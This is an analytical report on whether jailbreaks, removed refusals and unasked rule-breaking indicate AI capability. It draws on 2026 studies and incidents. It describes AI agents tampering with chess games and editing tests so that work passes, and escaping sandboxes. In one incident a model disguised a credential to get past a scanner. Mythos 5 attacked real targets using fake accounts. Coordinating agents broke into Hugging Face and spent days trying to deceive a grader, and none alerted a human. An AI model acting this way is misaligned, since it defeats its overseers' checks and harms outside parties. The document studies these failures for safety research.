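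Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost no less performance when jailbroken than smaller ones, and that models lost no more on harder mathematics than on easier problems. Their result on model size may differ from Zhu and colleagues' partly because of the models they compared. Llama's 405-billion-parameter version scored only 1.2 points higher than the 70-billion one on school mathematics, so a trend would be hard to detect. Several of Nikolić and colleagues' attacks also had another model translate or rewrite the request, whereas Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and codes that preserve the question exactly. Zhu and colleagues' result is the better guide to current models, though it comes from one company's models.

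### What the jailbreak contributes

Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did normally. Anyone who saw only the jailbroken answers would be right to conclude that the model was very capable. But the jailbreak didn't add that capability, because the model was at least as capable before it. A small drop in performance after a jailbreak is evidence that the model itself is capable.

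On the protocol test, Opus's average didn't change, so if some jailbreaks lowered its score, others must have raised it. Such small differences are likely due to chance, and no model's average rose on any test.

Jailbreaks can still seem to make a model smarter, because the way a user asks a question greatly affects how well the model answers. On the science test, the models averaged 53.7% when they had to answer immediately and 78.5% with the best of the ten ways of asking. Many jailbreaks are long and tell the model to act as an expert or work through a problem in steps. A user who compares such a jailbreak with the question alone might see a real improvement and credit the jailbreak, although a harmless request to think carefully would have worked at least as well.

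A jailbreak doesn't have to reduce a model's accuracy much. The strongest one that Zhu and colleagues tested came from an automated search for text that gets past Anthropic's filters. It got through 92% to 100% of the time, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy, probably because the jailbreak left the question itself intact. They therefore advise developers not to count on the jailbreak tax, the loss of accuracy a jailbreak causes, as protection.

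### Does safety training lower reasoning scores?

A jailbreak changes only a model's input, so it can't repair any damage that safety training has done. A weaker version of the popular belief could therefore still be true, namely that the model would have been smarter if its developer had never trained it to refuse.

Researchers call a loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training the safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which rules out by definition the possibility of no loss. The definition in *SAVeR²* (2026) is more useful. It measures the change in a model's reasoning score after safety training and counts a tax only if the score falls.

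Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured safety and reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter model. Earlier training had made it much better at reasoning but much more likely to give harmful answers. They then trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals, in two versions. One paired each harmful question with the same kind of brief reasoning and an immediate refusal, and the other used refusals with long reasoning.

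| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on brief refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the brief refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The model may have learned to stop thinking early on every kind of question. Training on refusals with long reasoning lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points but left it much less safe than the brief refusals did. The paper that introduced the long-reasoning examples had reported that training on them could even improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of theirs.

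In a model from DeepSeek, training on the same long-reasoning examples lowered the science test score by just 1 point. A related DeepSeek model had written those examples, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training does less damage when the examples resemble the model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this idea. Rewriting the brief refusals in the style of the model being trained improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training, and the loss in reasoning was larger when the styles differed more. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has models write their own safety examples and reports a good balance of safety and reasoning in Qwen3 models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds examples of well-behaved AI to the text that a model first learns from, which had only a marginal effect on general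 ability.

The safety tax therefore exists in some models, but its size depends heavily on how the developer does the safety training. These experiments mostly used small open models that were given a short round of safety training. Measuring the tax in a commercial model would require a version without safety training, which outsiders rarely get. The studies also measure test scores, and a model could keep its scores while its writing became less varied or original.

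### Models with their refusals removed

When a model's internal numbers, or weights, are public, researchers can edit them so that the model stops refusing, a technique known as abliteration. If refusals had been suppressing better reasoning, the edited model should score higher.

Removing a model's refusals mostly doesn't improve its performance. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared 42 models edited in this way with their originals on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and programming. The average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), four of six edited models improved on a general exam, by at most 0.7 points, and the other two lost up to 2.1. Random edits of the same kind in that study produced gains of up to 0.5 points, so the small improvements from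 removing refusals are probably noise.

Scores in mathematics and hard reasoning often fall more. Young's *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), an earlier comparison of editing tools, found that changes in school mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), the changes in four small models ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 9.2. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that scores on difficult reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, with two exceptions.

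These losses don't prove that refusing helps a model reason, because the edit may damage other abilities by accident. The edit also can't restore anything that safety training has erased. But if a smarter model were intact behind the refusals, the edit should have produced larger and more consistent gains.

The best evidence that refusals can hide a model's ability comes from security agents. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) tested four models, along with versions modified to refuse less, on 30 tasks such as locating a flaw in a program. The larger of two Gemma models succeeded in 0.7% of runs and its modified version in 14.0%. For the smaller one, success rose from zero to 10.7%. But success fell from 5.3% to 2.0% for a Qwen model and from 3.3% to zero for a Llama model.

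Removing refusals can't directly explain the larger Gemma model's gain, because the original never visibly refused in those runs. It more often failed to name the right part of the program. The modified Gemma models were also better at ordinary programming tasks, where refusals should hardly matter. Safety training might have made the originals more hesitant in ways that don't look like refusals, but outsiders made the modified versions and may have changed other things. David and Gervais don't treat the comparison as isolating the effect of safety training.

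A later study found a similar gain, but it reversed in another setup. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared two newer models with versions edited to remove refusals, using two sets of security tasks. Three of the four comparisons showed no clear difference. In the fourth, the original GLM model solved 22 of 120 tasks and the edited one solved 36. On the same tasks, using hosting companies' versions of the models and different agent software, the original solved 69 and the edited one 56. The edited models in the two setups may not have been identical, so the reversal doesn't prove that the first gain was chance. But the original's score tripled between the setups, a much larger change than removing refusals produced in either.

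## Getting round its own limits: ability and inclination

How often an agent breaks its own rules unasked depends on both inclination and ability:

P(breaks the rule) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

A more capable model is generally more likely to succeed at getting round its limits, but it may be more or less likely to try. Whether it tries depends on how the developer trained it and even on the wording of the task.

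### Tasks that no model can finish honestly

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research told language models to beat a chess engine far stronger than any of them. The models played by typing commands on a computer, so they could also tamper with the game, for example by changing the stored position. According to the third version of the paper, OpenAI's o3 tampered in 88% of runs and never won fairly. An earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs.

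GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which do not reason at length before they act, tampered only when the researchers told them that normal play would not work. They evidently had some ability to tamper but weren't inclined to do it by default.

The tampering doesn't show how well o3 plays chess. It also isn't clear that o3 disobeyed anyone, because the task was to win and the rule against tampering was only implied. Most people would take that rule for granted, but a model that follows instructions very literally might not.

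*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity. It took ordinary programming tasks, each with a written description and a set of tests that check the finished program, and altered the tests to contradict the description. If a correct program should return 2, an altered test might accept only 3. The agent was instructed to follow the description, to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to edit the tests. An honest agent fails every task, so the pass rate measures how often an agent cheats.

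One set of tasks involved repairing large software projects, with a single expected value changed in each. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48%. Zhong and colleagues observed that more capable models generally cheated more. Among the Claude models, though, the two newer and more capable ones cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

These rates depend on the task and the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. On a version of those problems whose tests contradicted one another, it cheated 92% of the time under loosely worded instructions and 1% under the strictest wording. The same change in wording reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. The wording did not significantly affect the models' performance on the original problems, which could be solved without cheating. This is unusually clean evidence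 that inclination can change while ability stays the same.

Zhong and colleagues also tried giving agents a way to hand a faulty task back to a person. On the large projects with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Opus 4.1. OpenAI's models therefore probably cheated in some cases because they had no acceptable way to stop.

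Much of the cheating took hardly any skill. On those same projects, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade but nothing prevented. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, some of which left the tests unchanged. The cheating rate includes only successful attempts, so it depends a little on ability, but almost any competent programming model could have cheated by editing the tests.

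### Breaking in with permission

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured ability by asking models to exploit 898 real software flaws. For each flaw, the agent received the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It then had two hours to turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret reachable only by running code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have. Another agent checked that the attack used the given flaw and not an easier one.

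In 193 of the tasks, the flaw was in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agent's program started inside a sandbox and had to get out by attacking the kernel, so these tasks were in effect authorized sandbox escapes.

Wang and colleagues first ran all the tasks with standard defences off, such as the one that places a program's data at unpredictable addresses in memory. They then turned the defences on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

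| Model | Solved, of 898 | Kernel tasks solved, of 193 | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview was about ten times as likely as Opus 4.6 to succeed with defences off, and only the top three models succeeded with defences on. In the spring of 2026, a break-in through sound defences was therefore strong evidence that one of the best models had done it.

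The models also differed in how well they used extra time. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all of its successes in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still achieving new ones well after the second hour. This supports the view that much of the improvement in newer models is in endurance, as some security specialists concluded from the Hugging Face break-in.

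Agents often reached the secret through a flaw other than the one in the task. Wang and colleagues don't count these cases as successes, though they consider them a sign of ability. Counting them would raise Mythos Preview's total to 226 and GPT-5.5's to 210. The top four models stay in the same order either way, so the scoring rule matters less here than it did for METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol.

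ExploitGym doesn't prove that the ability to break in rises with general capability. Wang and colleagues tested only seven models, gave each a single attempt per task, and did not score their general capability. The models also ran in different agent software, and the GLM model's results in Zabihi and Pelaseyed's study suggest that this can affect performance a lot. The ability also isn't a single quantity. GPT-5.5 solved fewer tasks than Mythos Preview overall but almost twice as many kernel tasks, and each solved dozens of tasks that the other did not.

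Opus 4.7 is the most interesting exception, because it came out after Opus 4.6 but solved only 7 tasks, while Opus 4.6 solved 15. With numbers that small, the difference could be chance. But if we include attacks through other flaws, Opus 4.7 reached the secret 9 times, compared with 36 for Opus 4.6, and that difference is unlikely to be chance. Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited and stopped. It spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, while Opus 4.6 spent 67. Opus 4.6's successful attempts took 18 minutes on average, so it would also have missed some of them if it had stopped that early.

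Giving up early could reflect a lack of ability or of inclination. Opus 4.7 may have been worse at judging which flaws it could exploit, or its training may have made it less willing to keep attacking. Wang and colleagues had turned off the companies' filters, but they couldn't remove what the models had learned in safety training, and GPT-5.4 openly refused 36 tasks. Even a test in which models are told to break in measures their ability only if they are fully trying.

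### A model that kept trying

The best example of high capability and rule-breaking in the same model comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In the spring of 2026, an internal general-purpose model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods.

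During an internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on the company's Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which said to submit results on GitHub. Its sandbox was supposed to block access to outside sites, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and published the result.

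Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they hit such a barrier. OpenAI says they were less persistent and failed to find weaknesses. So the new model differed from them in both ability and inclination, and we can't tell from the episode which difference mattered more. An older model that had kept looking for an hour might have found the same weakness.

The model also had two conflicting instructions, and the escape can be read as a poor choice between them. In another case, which is harder to excuse, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and told the user it was doing so.

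OpenAI paused access to the model and trained it further. The company had noticed that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and training this model to retain them helped it stay within its limits for longer. The rule-breaking here came partly from a lack of ability, and a more capable model would have broken fewer rules.

### Newer models that break out less, and more

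The clearest evidence that inclination can fall as ability rises comes from Anthropic's Mythos models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

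The drop can't be due to a loss of ability. Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose, so getting out took little skill, and Mythos 5.2 was the stronger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the version in between, reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's cybersecurity tests. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) rightly describes the drop as a lower "tendency" to escape.

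Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 left the weakened sandbox at almost the same rate, although they differed in ability. In a test where models had to rediscover 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%.

OpenAI's models have moved in the opposite direction, at least on one test. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked each model to complete a cybersecurity exercise and recorded whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the outside world. GPT-6 Astra attacked such targets more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The test ran without OpenAI's filters, so it measured what the model attempts rather than what the finished product allows.

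Differences between models can also be large when the task is identical. In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that agents had attacked real people and organisations during one of its exercises. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had no barrier to break. It had run the exercise 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent did something unsanctioned on the live internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

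Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10 runs. Mythos 5 made 43 runs in total, so it did this in 21% of them. The other models together did it in one of 79 runs, or about 1%, and the model in that run was GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the other models may have been less able to carry out such an attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol was among the most capable models available at the time. The gap is probably largely due to how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

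### What an unasked escape says about ability

We can calculate the likelihood ratio directly from the rates in these experiments. It favours the more capable of two models if it is above 1 and the less capable one if it is below 1.

| Test | More capable model | Less capable model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel tasks, told to break out | GPT-5.5, 11.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% | 22 |
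| Chess, unasked | o3, 88% | o1-preview, 36% | 2.4 |
| Impossible programming tasks, unasked | GPT-5, 76% | Claude Sonnet 4, 48% | 1.6 |
| Impossible programming tasks, unasked | Claude Opus 4.1, 54% | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 70% | 0.8 |
| Weakened sandbox, unasked | Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.1% | Claude Opus 5.5, 3.3% | 0.9 |
| Weakened sandbox, unasked | Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.1% | Claude Mythos 5, 39% | 0.08 |

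The pairs are not a random sample, and the ratio of 22 depends on a single success by Opus 4.6. Still, the more capable model succeeds far more often when researchers tell models to break out of a real barrier, whereas the ratio may be above or below 1 when models break a rule unasked and the barrier is weak.

Suppose a run in the weakened sandbox is equally likely to have come from Mythos 5 or the smarter Mythos 5.2. If the model used outside credentials, the chance that it was Mythos 5.2 falls from 50% to about 7%, so anyone who took the break-out as a sign of the smarter model would be wrong about 93% of the time.

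If the model stayed inside, the chance that it was Mythos 5.2 rises only to 61%, because Mythos 5 also stayed inside most of the time. After ten scenarios without a break-out, the chance would be 99%, assuming the scenarios are independent. Staying inside is therefore evidence that the model is the more capable of these two. That connection depends entirely on Anthropic's training, so an observer could not use it to judge another company's models.

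A stronger barrier would help the more capable model's case, because ability would then matter too. The likelihood ratio for an escape is the ratio of how often the two models try multiplied by the ratio of how often they succeed:

ratio = (3.1% / 39%) × (Mythos 5.2's success rate / Mythos 5's success rate)

This assumes that a better barrier wouldn't change how often each model tries. An escape would be more likely to come from Mythos 5.2 than from Mythos 5 only if Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded more than 12.6 times as often. Even the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, 157 to 15, is only about 10.5 times. If Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded twice as often, an escape would still be about six times as likely to come from Mythos 5.

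### Small models and open doors

Some of the rule-breaking that made news in 2026 took almost no ability. Fortune reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

Haiku 4.5 is a modest model by the standards of 2026, and was the weakest in Zhu and colleagues' study. It can easily send a tip through a public web form, and so could considerably weaker models. The incident matters because the tip reached a real police force, which depended on what the model was connected to rather than on its intelligence.

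The same goes for the attacks by Anthropic's models on outside companies, because the models needed no unknown software flaw to get online (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic later found an earlier incident, from January 2026, that involved a preliminary version of Opus 4.6. The finished Opus 4.6 solved one of ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks, so it would rarely have escaped from a sound sandbox with standard defences off, and might never have escaped with them on.

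Kimi K3's escape belongs in the same group. The sandbox that Frontier Security used was faulty, so the escape is little evidence of the model's ability. The testers concluded that Kimi lacked restraint, which is a more sensible inference from a weak barrier, but a single test can't establish it. Kimi may not have recognised that it was crossing a boundary, and the evidence would be stronger if other models had stayed inside the same sandbox. Kimi attacked nobody after it escaped, but it had no need to, so this is little evidence of restraint.

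Low rates of trouble can also reflect a lack of opportunity. Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet found three incidents. In the UK institute's exercise, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs. The figures come from different models, tasks and ways of counting, and the first scan missed some transcripts. Still, the difference is so large that a rate from one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

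### Awareness of being tested

Mythos 5.2, the newer model in the Mythos comparison, may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic reported that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the suspicion did improve its behaviour, the 3.1% figure might apply only when the model suspects a test.

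A simple calculation shows how much suspicion it would take to explain the whole drop. Let q be the share of scenarios in which suspicion stops the model from breaking a rule, and r the rate at which it breaks the rule in the rest. Then

observed rate = (1 − q) × r

If Mythos 5.2's underlying rate were still 39%, suspicion would have to restrain the model in 92% of scenarios (q = 92%) to produce the observed rate of 3.1%. If suspicion restrained it in half of them, the underlying rate would be 6.2%, still far below Mythos 5's.

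A figure of 92% is possible, though it sounds extreme. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That was a different test, and considering the possibility doesn't mean the model acted on it. But its suspicions were frequent enough to account for the drop if they strongly affected its behaviour.

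A model that suspects a scenario is fictional doesn't always behave better. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that after the July incident, the institute was at first unsure how far the agents had believed they were in a fictional scenario. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later studied the question in simulated copies of the exercise, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

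Mythos 5's belief that nothing was real, then, seems to have been more of an excuse than a mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less trust when a model suspects it is being tested, because expecting to be observed gives it a reason to behave well that it may not have elsewhere.

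XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Both explanations can be true. If Mythos 5 used its suspicion of being evaluated as an excuse, and its successor treats the same suspicion as a reason for caution, then training has changed how the model responds to that suspicion.

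The objection is a reason to doubt how safe Mythos 5.2 is, but it doesn't show that breaking out is a sign of intelligence. A model that holds back because it suspects a test still has the ability to break out, so its low escape rate reflects inclination, even if that inclination depends on who might be watching. Recognising a test also takes some ability. If more capable models are better at recognising tests and tend to behave when they recognise one, escapes in tests will become rarer as capability rises, and a high escape rate will be even weaker evidence of a capable model.

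Records of real work partly avoid this problem, because real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's existing tests had missed its long-running model's behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model. The company built new tests from those incidents and reports that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use.

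## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Much of the early commentary on the Hugging Face break-in relied on guesses about what the agents had done. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a detailed account, and METR published the findings of three outside researchers. These publications contain evidence for both sides of the argument over intelligence. The agents discovered and combined previously unknown software flaws, but many of them already had the answer they needed, and the attack did not raise their scores.

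### From a missing file to another company's servers

The events leading to the break-in began two months earlier, during training. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the files through an internal server that supplied software packages. A few days later, on 12 May, another agent left a note on the same server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an unofficial message board.

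By late May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and in late June they gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI had several warnings. In May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. In June, staff traced a security alert to the agents but decided the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the server, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The people leading the response did not realise that agents had been communicating.

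Testing resumed on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on an ExploitGym task and retrieve the task's secret string, called the flag. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

On 8 July, agents that were stuck started a new message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents found a new way onto the internet, and on 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day, agents used stolen access and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to read internal files and then run their own commands. Within 13 hours of running commands on one machine, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.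 About 700 agents took part in the break-in.

The agents copied some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Most of the attackers stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained control of the package server with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They then took over one of OpenAI's research clusters.

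### What took skill

The strongest evidence of the agents' skill is that they got out of the sandbox, which OpenAI had tested, by combining flaws in the package server that its maker had not known about. This escape took more than known tricks, though Ptacek may still be right that a 2025 model could escape from most networks.

The agents also organised themselves. One with a large computing budget became the main coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originally came from it. The coordinator had taken over from an agent that had the same task but less budget left. That agent passed on its notes, so the work continued beyond a single agent's run.

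Some of the work required more than one agent. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, and the grader ran only after that, so agents left behind programs that would report to the board on what the grader did. An agent that set one up risked failing its task and gained nothing from it. METR thinks that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones alone, which gives some support to Wallace's remark about an explosion in intelligence.

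A smaller project looked much like ordinary research. An agent reported that its computer had crashed and restarted, and others hoped that a restart could swap their task's program for an easier one. They first blamed a shortage of memory, but dropped the idea when many agents reported restarts with little memory in use. They then built automatic logging to collect better data. They also confidently predicted when the next restarts would come, but were wrong.

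### Looking for a check that did not exist

Soon after starting the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task from public information. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood Research member of METR's team, says this took them less than four hours. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the one they calculated.

They kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. This was reasonable, since their instructions said they would fail if they used any flaw but the given one, and the public ExploitGym paper described such a check. OpenAI's version didn't include it. Agents that had seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the grader to find it in their records. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader.

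This also explains most of the attack on Hugging Face. In its first account, in July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for test solutions. METR's team examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were seeking information about the grader or access to it, while 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. An agent could have several motives. The main one seemed to be the grader for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the motives and METR had little time to check its work.

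The plan was weak even on the agents' own assumptions. Breaking into another company added more evidence of cheating to their records. They also seemed unconcerned about their written reasoning, which a grader with the full record could have read. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help. Some thought it might host parts of the test, but METR couldn't determine whether they had good reason to.

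OpenAI says the effort did not improve the agents' scores, and it may have kept some of them from passing. METR thinks the agents that stopped on 12 July probably had no chance to submit, although the method for calculating their flags had been on the board for days.

The agents' cooperation was uneven too. Agents blocked one another's commands and ignored requests to pause. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Agents also accepted goals from strangers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had stopped because it was not authorised to run commands on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission, though the other agent had no authority to give it.

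Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. One vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

### Capability, training and impossible tasks

In July, OpenAI described the unreleased model as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Schneier wrote that it was "almost certainly GPT-6". Both descriptions suggested that the break-in came from a leap in intelligence. OpenAI has since said that the model was a research prototype, never intended for release, and that it was comparable in scale to Sol. It may still have been more capable, since training can improve a model without making it larger. But OpenAI had trained it specifically for persistence and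 for collaboration between agents.

METR estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on this model and 5% on Sol. These shares alone don't show whether the special training mattered, because neither OpenAI nor METR has published how many agents were running on each model in total. If Sol accounted for 5% of all the agents, agents on the two models were equally likely to join the attack.

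The training itself provides better evidence, because in it the model practised something close to what it later did. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply.

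The tasks mattered as well. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(93% / 198) ÷ (7% / 700) ≈ 47

The figures also imply that the agents discussed at most 15 of the 700 tasks that a model had solved before. Agents that could finish their tasks had little reason to look for help, so getting involved in this test was mostly a sign of having an unsolved task and is not evidence of how clever the agent was.

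The unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved with the given flaw, which would be 269 to 359 tasks, well over the 198 that went unsolved. OpenAI's grader ignored the method, so models may have passed some of those 269 to 359 by another route. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board, partly because they had more time to find it.

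Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because an agent can report that it is stuck. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks outside systems while working on ExploitGym. In early experiments, the rate of attacks fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's products. As with the stricter wording in ImpossibleBench, most of the drop probably occurred because the model was less inclined to attack, though the software may also have limited what it could do.

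The most plausible explanation is that the agents looked for a workaround because their tasks were impossible and their training had rewarded them for finding one. A less capable model with the same training might have tried just as hard without getting past the package server.

### Readings by outside experts

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that the system had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, which appeared before the August findings. This is hard to defend, since OpenAI had asked the agents to use one particular flaw. Woodward also said that the agent had not invented a wholly new method of hacking, and that it stood out for how it combined flaws and kept going. His claim about the method has held up better, because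 a previously unknown flaw can still be of a familiar type.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was willing to call the behaviour "rogue" in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. METR's evidence fits this reading best. Its researchers found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

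That evidence also counts against Schneier's comparison of the model to a genie that grants a wish in a way its owner did not want. He wrote that the model took the easier path because it "didn't understand the difference" between doing the exercise and stealing a solution. Many agents did understand the difference, and they lacked restraint more than comprehension. The elaborate deception also took days of work, so it was hardly the easier path.

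Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the startup Abundant Security, said that OpenAI's testing was normal but the models had become more capable. He expected people to look back on the incident as a turning point in AI safety. He is probably right that earlier models would not have got as far. But he acknowledged that he didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup, and the details that came out later make capability a smaller part of the explanation.

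The computer scientist Cal Newport gave the least dramatic interpretation in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, a response to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had described "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. In his view, a "swarm" is mostly a way to keep prompts short. Newport said that when the record of an agent's earlier steps grows too long, the program that runs the agent hands part of the job to a second loop with a fresh prompt.

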